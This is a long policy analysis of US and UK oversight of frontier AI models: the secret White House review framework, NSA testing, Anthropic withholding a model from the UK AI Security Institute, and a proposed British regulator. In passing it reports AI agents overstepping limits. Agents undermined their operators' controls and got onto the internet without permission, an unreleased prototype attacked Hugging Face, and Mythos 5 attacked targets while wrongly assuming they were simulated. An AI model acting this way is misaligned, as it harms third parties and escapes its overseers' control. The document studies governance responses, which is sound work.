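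CAISI also writes guidance. On 16 October 2026, under its new name, it joined the NSA and CISA in publishing ten voluntary practices for incidents that occur while developers train and test models. The practices cover agents that undermine their operators' controls without being told to, as OpenAI's agents did in July. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* says they include notifying the government and confirming that agents are contained before they resume work. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* also lists using independent external auditors.

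This guidance is closer to the framework duties than the NSA's benchmark. A checker could have used it to ask whether OpenAI had confirmed containment before restarting its cyber evaluations on 7 July. But developers can ignore the practices without breaking any rule.

### A framework known only to the companies

On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete. The White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Officials went over it with the industry the next day, and three sources told Axios that only participating companies would get the details (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

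The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, found the same on 13 October. The White House does not appear to have published it since.

Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say who took part, so the public record of participants is incomplete. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies in the process, but this does not establish that all six have handed over a model. The White House announced no agreements after meeting the companies, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In late August, the NSA's deputy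 director did not say which companies were participating, though the agency wanted access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

GPT-6 Astra is the only model known to have gone through the process. In early September, Sam Altman confirmed that OpenAI had submitted it for review and called the process "productive", CBS News reports. OpenAI's system card had not mentioned the submission. The public still does not know which agency tested the model, what the agency found, or whether the NSA's director designated Astra a covered frontier model.

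The dates suggest a fairly short review. Officials presented the framework to companies on 4 August, and Astra's release to selected organisations began 30 days later, on 3 September. Unless the government already had access to the model under the CAISI agreement, OpenAI would have had to submit it on 4 August for a full 30-day review to finish before the release.

Some critics doubt that the process is voluntary. On 26 June, before the framework existed, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It released the model more widely after the administration gave its approval in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, describes the export controls imposed on Anthropic's models two weeks before that launch as an implicit threat to every other developer. Those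 controls did not depend on any formal test or agreed threshold, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

The criticism is plausible, because a company that had just watched a rival's models go offline would hesitate to refuse a request. But it does not show how the August framework works in practice, since both events came earlier. Even if the government can block a release by threatening the developer, it can do so without checking whether the developer followed its own safety framework.

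### The government's threshold and the developer's

The NSA tests a model against the government's threshold, which may differ from the developer's. Suppose the government sets its threshold at the ability to break into hardened military networks, and a new OpenAI model cannot do this. The NSA's director does not designate the model, but it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well defended company, which puts it at OpenAI's High level. If OpenAI releases it without the safeguards required at that level, the company violates its own framework even though the model fell below the government's threshold.

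A model can also exceed the government's threshold while OpenAI complies with its own framework. Suppose the classified test allows a skilled operator to guide the model, and with that guidance the model breaks into many hardened systems. The NSA's director then designates it a covered frontier model. OpenAI's Critical level applies only if a model can do this without human help, so OpenAI could correctly place it at High, apply the safeguards for that level and release it.

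Designation as a covered model does not mean that a model has failed the test, and the order does not require its developer to fix anything. Because the threshold for designation is secret, someone who learned that a model had been designated could not tell whether it should also have crossed a threshold in its developer's framework.

The table sets out what the review described in the order could reveal about each framework duty.

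| Framework duty | What the government could learn |
|---|---|
| Testing | Which version it received and when, but not which tests the developer ran |
| Threshold judgement | How well the model hacks, but nothing on biology, chemistry or AI self-improvement |
| Safeguards | Perhaps nothing, as the benchmark concerns abilities; the unpublished framework may go further |
| Security | Nothing about how the developer protects its own copies of the weights |
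| Internal review | Nothing |
| Holding back | Whether the developer waited for the government, but not whether its framework required a halt |
| Publication | Nothing, and classification might prevent the developer from publishing the results |

The test would be most useful for threshold judgements in cybersecurity, where the NSA probably knows more about real attacks than any developer. Reviewers may also learn things that the order does not mention. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that participating companies could face more probing questions about their training data and their own red-teaming results. Their answers could help show whether a developer ran the tests it promised. A presidential memorandum issued three days after the order directs the NSA and other agencies to work with the industry on the security of data centres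 and AI technology. This assistance could improve the protection of model weights, but it is not an audit.

The Congressional Research Service identifies three possible gaps: developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. Internal models, such as the prototype that attacked Hugging Face, are another gap because without a planned release, there is no date from which to count back 30 days. OpenAI could have asked the government to assess the prototype during development, but doing so would have been voluntary.

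### Research centres as assessors

On 9 October 2026, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy organisation, criticised the NSA's double role. On the memo's reading, the order gives the NSA's director a part in setting the standard and the final decision on each model, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. A mistake could delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one out without the safeguards it needs. Developers cannot see what the benchmark contains or check that the NSA applies it equally to their competitors, so they have less reason to volunteer.

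The memo proposes that federally funded research and development centres do the testing. These are non-profit institutions, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, that carry out classified work for the government. Their contracts restrict outside work, so AI companies cannot become their paymasters. The full text, in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, describes five steps:

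1. The agencies named in the order write the classified benchmarks.
2. A developer volunteers a model, the Defense Department assigns a centre, and the developer gives that centre access.
3. The centre tests the model in an isolated environment and keeps the full logs and code versions.
4. It reports, for each standard, whether the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it or remains undetermined.
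5. The NSA's director decides whether to designate the model.

The model for this is FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which independent assessors write the security report and an agency official decides whether to accept the risk. The memo suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, with 15 to 30 evaluations a year at the start. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, because early access to a powerful model is a commercial advantage and the order does not define who qualifies.

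The Federation of American Scientists gives two reasons for not choosing CAISI. The first is that CAISI has too little money and staff to finish reviews in 30 days. This reason is weak, because even the lowest first-year cost estimate for the research centres is three times what Congress gives CAISI, and the same money could expand CAISI instead. The second is that the order keeps authority with national security agencies. This is a fair reading of the text, though CAISI's agreements allow for classified testing.

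The proposal would make measurement errors easier to catch and would create a record whenever an official overruled a centre's report. However, the centres would be less independent of the government than of the companies. Every centre the memo recommends has a sponsor among the agencies that carry out the order, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would assign the work. The memo itself describes the centres as "not perfectly insulated". They would still measure models against the government's threshold, and their reports would be classified. The preserved logs and code versions may be the most valuable part of the plan for checking a safety framework, because they could later establish which version of a model the government had tested.

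### The security case for classification

The government has good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model on them, even by accident, and the score would then overstate the model's ability against unfamiliar targets. OpenAI suspected that this had happened with Astra on a public set of browser flaws. Publishing realistic tasks might also reveal which weaknesses the government worries about in its own systems.

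Results can be just as sensitive. On 2 December 2026, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office announced that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies did not name the affected systems. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but naming the systems could have shown attackers where to look before their owners upgraded them.

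Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat whose bill would make reviews compulsory, argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk. His point about clearances applies less to the research centres, which already do classified work. Concentrating the work in government also carries a risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding model details and information on cyber threats would be an attractive target.

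None of this explains why the framework's rules and the list of participating companies must also be secret. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the benchmarks classified but publishing a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, that tells developers whether they face a review. Hardware export controls similarly use public measures such as processor speed. A public screen would be cruder than the classified test and might catch some harmless models, but it would let outsiders see which models should have been reviewed.

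### Outside auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a separate voluntary accord with the White House on their internal controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. In December they agreed that by the end of the year they would set up an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. They also aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review compliance with the accord by 31 January 2027.

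An auditor with access to approvals and incident records could check duties that the NSA's benchmark does not cover. Whether the auditor does so depends largely on its instructions, because the company hires the auditor and the board committee's task is to review compliance with the accord, not with the company's own safety framework. The milestones the White House announced in December do not include publishing the auditors' findings.

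## Claude Mythos 5.1: a model withheld from British testers

The White House's plans for reviewing models before release also affected testers abroad. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI. Newspapers later reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. They then reported that it had dropped the request. Officials have confirmed only parts of this, and the public still does not know which of that autumn's models the institute received.

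### The export controls of June 2026

British testers had seen three months earlier how quickly Washington could cut off access. In June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after a jailbreak was discovered, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, an Azerbaijani site's summary of Financial Times reporting. The controls barred all foreign nationals from the models, including those who worked for American AI companies. The European Commission objected that such measures should not discriminate against partners.

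The controls came too late to stop UK AISI from testing the models before release. On 16 June, four days after the directive, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both models before release. The ban on foreign nationals would seem to cover the institute's staff, but the government does not appear to have said whether they lost access before the controls ended on 30 June. In July the institute was running Mythos 5 in the cyber evaluations that led to its own security incident.

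The Financial Times reported in August that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government, had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks to Britain of a longer loss of access to the newest models.

### Release, request and reversal

tbreak reports that Anthropic released one underlying model under two names on 1 September. Claude Fable 5.1 went on general sale with safeguards that block some high-risk work in cybersecurity and science. Claude Mythos 5.1 has fewer of these restrictions, and TechSpot describes it as reserved for approved cybersecurity and life-sciences organisations. At first, all of these organisations were American. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement, which said the company was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad.

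About a week later, the Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not received Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, although the company had also released Claude 3 without the institute's involvement in 2024. A British government source told the Financial Times that national security officials feared the start of a trend. Some officials suspected that Anthropic had acted at the American government's request, but had no confirmation.

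In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter of 7 September, Byrne (2026) had already complained that UK AISI took almost two months to respond to his committee's request for a meeting. In a letter to Byrne that month, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it did not have access to Mythos 5.1. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, he wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He also pointed out that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and, in a passage quoted by Mint, said it could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps".

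On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to hold new models back from UK AISI until the US had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* cites Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The day after Politico's report, a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, whose story appeared in Business Standard.

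The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Neither the administration nor the two companies immediately responded when Reuters asked for comment (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, by then a cabinet member, said in a speech at Imperial College London that the government had been working with Washington and the companies "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release (The Tribune, *Build machines that serve us*). He said UK AISI was now testing the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon".

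### What officials have confirmed

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| UK AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 at its release | De Zoete's letter; Anthropic's announcement that only American organisations had it |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back | Unnamed American and British officials |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of that request | Suspicion among British officials; no confirmation from Anthropic or either government |
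| The White House withdrew the request | The Telegraph; Narayan confirmed talks about access and said testing was under way |
| UK AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon by 12 October | Narayan |
| UK AISI later received Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna | No public confirmation |

News reports have blurred some of these distinctions. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* calls the request a ban and gives it as the reason Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. This may be right, since a company free to choose its own partners would hardly need to coordinate with Washington before adding foreign ones. But the published accounts do not date the request, so it could have come after 1 September. Anthropic did not give UK AISI an explanation, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

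It is unclear from Narayan's speech which models the institute received. He named only Gemini 4 Argon, made by Google, which was not one of the two companies in Politico's report. The Indian Express notes that he did not specify all the models under evaluation, and that ministers have never confirmed a wider loss of access. It is also unclear whether UK AISI got Argon before Google's first users did. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* reports that Google had announced Argon on 30 September and planned to restrict it to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts.

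The reversal came too late for a pre-release test of Mythos 5.1, because American organisations had already been using the model for almost six weeks. It also came too late for Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, unless UK AISI had them before 22 September. ITPro linked these three models to the White House request, but neither company confirmed to ITPro that it had withheld its models.

### How voluntary access ends

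UK AISI gets access to a model only if the developer offers it and the developer's home government does not object. If either refuses, the institute has no legal remedy. Britain's memorandum with Anthropic and the statements from Bletchley and Seoul are not binding.

Politico's report describes a request rather than an order, but Anthropic had good reason to comply, having seen in June that the American government could take two of its models offline within hours. Britain has no comparable power over the company. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) begins with the factory inspectors whom Britain first appointed in 1833 because earlier laws had achieved little without enforcement. Those inspectors had a legal right to enter the mills, whereas UK AISI has to be invited. Even a law requiring testing before a model is sold in Britain might not have helped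 with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering it there.

Diplomacy was the remaining option. The Telegraph reported that Narayan lobbied for the reversal and gave some of the credit to a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. The reported reversal came 17 days after Politico's story. When Bloomberg asked Narayan whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but that he was confident UK AISI would be able to test the latest models.

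Access remained voluntary afterwards. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluations, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He also called for an international agreement under which independent experts could check how developers manage the risks.

Despite the threat to its access, UK AISI published its unflattering comparison of Astra with earlier OpenAI models on 28 September, four days after Politico's report.

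### The American argument and the British reply

The senior administration official told Politico that the United States wanted to review new models and secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. This concern is reasonable for models that can find unknown flaws in widely used software, because each additional organisation with access creates another chance of a leak. UK AISI's security incident in July strengthens the case for caution, though the official is not reported to have mentioned it.

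The concern justifies a short delay better than an open-ended one, and the reports include no deadline for the American review. The official said that reviewing models first had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Yet UK AISI had tested Astra before its release only weeks earlier. The official's statement is consistent with that test if American agencies reviewed Astra first, but then their review did not prevent a British one.

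Withholding Mythos 5.1 also gave less protection than it might seem. Customers could use the same underlying model, under the name Fable 5.1, from the first day, so the restriction applied only to the version with fewer safeguards. That version is more dangerous in the wrong hands, but Anthropic had already given it to a number of American organisations. Adding one government institute would have increased the risk of a leak only somewhat, provided the institute had fixed the problems behind its July incident.

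The British government avoided arguing with Washington in public. It said it was still working closely with the US government and that the risks "do not stop at national borders". Cross-border risk is a good reason to cooperate, but it is not a reason for Britain to see a model before the Americans have finished with it.

Narayan's speech contains part of a better answer, which is that Britain has systems to protect too. He said two government pilots using frontier AI had helped find and fix more than a thousand vulnerabilities, and that the government's central monitoring service had cut the time taken to fix weaknesses from 50 days to eight. If early access helps the United States secure its systems before attackers get similar abilities, it would help Britain in the same way, and a six-week delay would harm both countries.

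### What a missing test says about adherence

Anthropic did not break its safety framework by withholding Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, because the Responsible Scaling Policy does not commit Anthropic to a British government test of each model. The missing test also does not show whether Anthropic ran its own tests properly or followed its internal approval steps.

The public evidence suggests that Anthropic did not withhold Mythos 5.1 because it expected an embarrassing result, which could have been a warning sign. Anthropic kept the model from every foreign organisation, not only from testers, and said it was working with the American government to widen access. If a developer withholds models because its government asks it to, it will withhold safe and dangerous ones alike, so outsiders can infer nothing about a model from the lack of a test.

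The public lost independent evidence on two framework duties, threshold judgements and safeguards. The loss matters more because the previous model, Mythos 5, was behind most of the unsanctioned actions in UK AISI's July evaluations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later ran simulated versions of the most serious case (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, without valid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

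UK AISI was the obvious body to check whether Mythos 5.1 still did this. It could presumably have bought access to Fable 5.1 like any other customer and learned something from that, but it had lost the deeper access needed to see how the model behaved with fewer safeguards.

American testers may have tested the model instead, since ITPro reports that Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to similar organisations in the United States. If CAISI was among them, the model may have had a thorough government test. But the public hears far less about CAISI's tests of American models than about UK AISI's, so replacing a British test with an American one can leave the public with less evidence, even if the American test is just as good.

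De Zoete's defence is that the institute still tests models representing the industry's main advances. This is convincing if the purpose is to track what AI can do, because missing one model makes little difference. But a safety framework applies to each model separately, so Anthropic had to judge Mythos 5.1 against its thresholds whatever UK AISI found in Astra.

The public knows about this missing test only because a government source spoke to a newspaper and a parliamentary committee received a letter. Outsiders cannot tell whether UK AISI tested Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna before release, tested them later or never received them.

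## The British proposal for a regulator alongside the AI Security Institute

When Anthropic left UK AISI out of the testing of Claude Mythos 5.1, the institute had no law it could use to insist on taking part. In November 2026, eleven weeks after the model's release, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recommended such a law. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps in Britain's protections against dangerous AI. According to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, the committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, with the power to stop a release.

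### The hearings before the report

The committee, which was called the Business and Trade Committee until that autumn, had trouble getting UK AISI to meet it. Its chair, Liam Byrne, complained about the wait on 7 September and said the institute had finally proposed a date in the conference recess, when members would be away. He called the meeting central to the committee's inquiry and asked for a reply by 15 September. The delay may have been ordinary disorganisation, but it still mattered because MPs are among the few outsiders who can question the institute in public about what it knows.

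The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, gave evidence on 13 October, after critics of the industry and executives from four AI companies. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's programme for the hearing, *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), lists him on the last of three panels. Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) reports that de Zoete acknowledged the institute cannot prevent a company from releasing a model, even one it considers dangerous. He said the institute does not certify, approve or reject models. Cat Little, the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, which now oversees the institute, confirmed that the whole system was voluntary for now.

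The committee had told the companies in advance what it might ask. One question in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) was whether developers should decide for themselves if a model needs independent testing, or whether the law should require it. The four companies disagreed about legislation, Infobae reports:

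- Liam Booth-Smith of Anthropic said that rules should be mandatory and that voluntary commitments were not enough.
- Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI wanted some mandatory elements, starting with incident reporting, as well as an international convention.
- Owen Larter of Google DeepMind, when MPs asked if he supported a binding legal framework, replied that the company's priority was standards.
- Rob Sherman of Meta welcomed the fact that Britain already had regulators for particular sectors.

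Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI thereby endorsed a regulator that could block their products, since reporting incidents is a much lighter duty than waiting for permission. But OpenAI has also argued for independent assessments and for rules on when AI development should slow or stop, according to TechRadar's *British lawmakers are finally getting serious about AI regulation*. TechRadar notes that such rules can help rich companies, which can afford expensive testing more easily than smaller rivals can.

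### Company promises and legal powers

Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, SCL reports. Duff Gordon gave a recent example, saying that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough" and its alignment had not progressed enough, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*.

This is real evidence that OpenAI will give up a release because of its own test results, but it does not show what OpenAI would do if UK AISI found a model dangerous and OpenAI's own tests did not. The closest cases are mixed. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before the institute had confirmed that the repaired safeguards worked. It released GPT-6 Astra after the institute had seen the model attack outsiders in simulation, though it published that result. UK AISI is not known to have told OpenAI in either case that the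 model was too dangerous to release. According to de Zoete, the institute would not give such a verdict, so a promise to respect its verdict would commit a company to very little.

The promise also leaves the company to decide what "unsafe" means. The committee heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. Companies can also revise their promises, as Anthropic did when it made its commitment to pause more conditional.

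A regulator with legal power would make that decision. A developer that disagreed would have to comply or challenge the order. The obligation would remain even if a rival released a model, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks both let the company relax some commitments in response to what competitors do.

A regulator that expects a court challenge may wait until its evidence is nearly conclusive, whereas a company acting under a voluntary commitment can respond to a suspicion, as Anthropic did when it strengthened the protections on Claude Opus 4. A law would work best if it let the regulator delay a release while a serious question remained open, but required stronger evidence for a lasting ban.

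### The gaps that affect checks on developers

The committee praised UK AISI's work but found that it depends on voluntary cooperation. Such cooperation does not guarantee that the institute gets models before release, that companies disclose incidents, or that anyone acts when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The table lists six of the ten gaps the committee identified, with cases that illustrate them.

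| Gap | Illustration | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No legal power to obtain models | UK AISI had no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 at its release | Developers of high-risk systems must give independent evaluators meaningful access |
| No independent verification of safety claims | OpenAI described no outside test behind its conclusion that Astra was below High in AI self-improvement | The regulator can require verification |
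| Too little control of internal use, training and testing | OpenAI's unreleased prototype attacked Hugging Face during an internal test | The regulator can pause high-risk training and testing |
| No required safety evidence before release | Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after the release | Developers must submit to an independently scrutinised assessment before deployment |
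| No mandatory incident reporting | OpenAI's agents got onto the internet without permission in May 2026; the public learned of it in August | Developers must report incidents and near misses |
| No power to stop a release | UK AISI cannot block a model it considers dangerous | The regulator can delay or prohibit deployment, or suspend a service |

The remedy for internal testing would extend checks furthest beyond what UK AISI does now, because testing before release misses models that nobody plans to release. It would also be the hardest to enforce because, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges, companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British jurisdiction. A British regulator could forbid OpenAI to sell a model in Britain, but it would struggle to stop OpenAI from testing one on a computer cluster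 in America. It would have a better chance of stopping a test by Google DeepMind, which is based in London.

A developer could also avoid the rules by not offering a model in Britain. British customers would lose access to the product and UK AISI might lose the chance to test it, while someone abroad could still use the model to attack British targets. The British market is large enough to limit how often companies would want to do this, but its size would give a regulator less leverage than an American or European one.

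### Ministers, the institute and the regulator

The committee would divide the work among three parties. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide what risks society should accept. UK AISI would give them technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the resulting requirements. The committee argues that companies, the public and Parliament are entitled to know who sets the limits and on what evidence, how to challenge them, and who acts when a developer exceeds them.

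UK AISI already advises ministers in this way. At the end of November it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it described itself as "highly uncertain" about this. Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, and the government asked the institute to publish it. Ministers would still have to turn such warnings into limits that a regulator could apply to a particular model, such as how much help with a biological weapon is too much. Britain has not defined such limits, and the committee lists this first among its ten gaps.

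An invented case shows how this system could handle a suspected breach of a safety framework. A developer is about to release a model in Britain. The developer's framework requires stronger safeguards if the model scores above 80 per cent on a test of practical biology, and the developer reports a score of 74 per cent. UK AISI runs the same test on a version of the model that does not refuse requests, and that version scores 88 per cent.

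At present, UK AISI would report its score to the developer. The developer might add the safeguards, or it might reply that UK AISI used unrealistic tools and that the company's own leaders had considered all the evidence. The developer could then release the model, and UK AISI could only publish the score, if its agreement with the developer allowed that.

Under the committee's proposal, the regulator could delay the release and require the developer to provide evidence for its claim. Besides repeating the test, an independent evaluator would ask which version of the model the developer had tested, how it had scored refusals, what its safety reviewers had read and when they had signed the approval. UK AISI could not get this information from the model itself.

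The evaluator might find that the developer had tested the model badly but judged it honestly, though the developer may still have broken its promise to test properly. Or the evaluator might find that an earlier run had scored 86 per cent and that someone had left it out of the report to the safety reviewers. That would be strong evidence that the developer had broken its framework, of a kind that government testing has not yet produced.

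The regulator would then have to decide whether to allow the release, based on the ministers' limits and not the developer's framework. If the model exceeded those limits and lacked the required safeguards, the regulator could prohibit its release. If the ministers' limit was looser than the developer's, the regulator might have to allow the release even though the developer had broken its own promise. Parliament could prevent this by legally requiring developers to follow their published frameworks, but companies might respond by writing weaker ones.

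The regulator could also open a case without UK AISI. Former employees told the committee about contractual and financial disincentives to speaking up, and the committee wants protected channels for whistleblowers. An employee who knew about the missing 86 per cent could report it directly to the regulator. Such reports may be more useful than any test for checking compliance with the duties on internal review and holding back, which leave almost no trace in a model's behaviour.

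The system would have to work quickly. UK AISI's most thorough tests take several weeks, and a review of company records would add to that. If the regulator could act only after both were finished, the developer could release the model in the meantime. The committee would also require a new assessment whenever a system's capabilities, safeguards or use changed materially. Since developers update their models often, the regulator would have to decide early which changes are material.

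### Earlier proposals for statutory powers

British parliamentarians had been discussing powers for the institute since its first year. When the Commons science committee raised concerns about access in 2024, it noted that the institute had no powers of compulsion, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. It also wanted the institute to publish a summary of its results and to say whether it had asked developers for changes. Publishing this information would have made the institute a more useful public check even without new powers. Computer Weekly reports that the committee otherwise preferred to work through Britain's existing regulators, and urged the next government to be ready to legislate quickly if those regulators lacked the powers they needed.

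In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a single statutory body to oversee AI. According to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, the body would set codes of practice, require transparency and impose sanctions. It would cover much more than dangerous frontier models, including profiling and the use of biometric data. LBC's *UK 'ill-euipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI* quotes the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, as saying the body should have "the teeth to ensure enforcement". "Single" means one AI regulator in place of rules scattered across sectors, so the proposal is compatible with keeping UK AISI as a separate research body.

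Australia is moving toward having both a regulator and an AI safety institute. On 10 November 2026, its government announced mandatory requirements for frontier AI companies, including independent evaluation and prompt incident reports, with a new safety regulator to enforce them. A parliamentary committee also recommended more money for the Australian AI Safety Institute, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

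### One body or two

Parliament could give the new powers to UK AISI instead of creating a regulator. The institute already employs experts in testing frontier models, who are scarce. A separate regulator would have to compete for them with both UK AISI and the companies. If it could not hire enough of them, it could not judge whether a developer's objection to a test was sound, and would have to rely on UK AISI's opinion anyway.

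The British committee's plan partly avoids this problem because independent evaluators would do much of the checking and the regulator would only have to order it. But someone has to choose and pay the evaluators. The committee hopes AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems for others, will become a British export industry, and its main customers would probably be developers. If each developer could choose its own evaluator, evaluators would have a reason to be lenient.

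The case for two bodies depends largely on companies being candid with testers. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI deep access to their safeguards and got help fixing them in return. If the same testers could ban the product, the companies' lawyers would probably want to review everything before it was shared. Even a law that compels a company to hand over a model cannot easily compel its engineers to mention a weakness that nobody has asked about.

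Separating the testers from the regulator would not preserve this candour if UK AISI had to pass on everything it learned. The Australian committee's recommendation for a similar problem would stop regulators from imposing penalties based on certain information that companies must report about potential unauthorised activity, though regulators could still investigate independently and punish what they found. A comparable rule in Britain could let UK AISI warn the regulator about a dangerous model without exposing the developer to a fine based on its own disclosures. The regulator would need to remain free to delay the release, since otherwise a developer could shield a dangerous model from delay by disclosing its faults.

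Another risk is capture, in which a public body comes to serve the companies it oversees. UK AISI is exposed to this risk because it needs the companies' goodwill and has hired several of its leaders from them. A regulator with a legal right to information would depend less on goodwill and could question the institute's conclusions as well as the company's, but it might still hire from the same companies. In her September letter, Chi Onwurah, the chair of the House of Commons science committee, objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had a clear conflict of interest because he was taking a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. A new regulator could face similar conflicts, so it would need its own rules on outside jobs.

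Two bodies would cost more than one. The government promised UK AISI an additional £120 million in the October 2026 budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, and a regulator would need further money for lawyers, investigators and some technical staff. That cost is probably small compared with the damage a single serious cyberattack can do, so the shortage of experts is a better objection to a second body than the expense.

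The committee's choice of two bodies seems right, mainly because it lets the institute keep the cooperative work that companies have valued. The people who run a test would also not have to defend an enforcement decision based on it. The advantage would be small, however, if Parliament created a regulator without the power to see internal records, because both bodies would then see much the same evidence that UK AISI sees today.

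### The government's position on legislation

The government began the year with a narrower approach. In May 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs that it was building expertise in UK AISI, developing an assurance industry and ensuring "robust regulation at the point of use". Such rules apply to, say, a hospital or bank that uses an AI system, but do little about a developer's internal tests, which take place before anyone outside the company uses the model. Narayan gave evidence to Byrne's committee in July, and eWEEK's article on his appearance described Britain as weighing a legal requirement for testing before deployment.

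In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He went a little further in his speech of 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*: "We will legislate wherever necessary." He also told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, but he had no power to make them comply.

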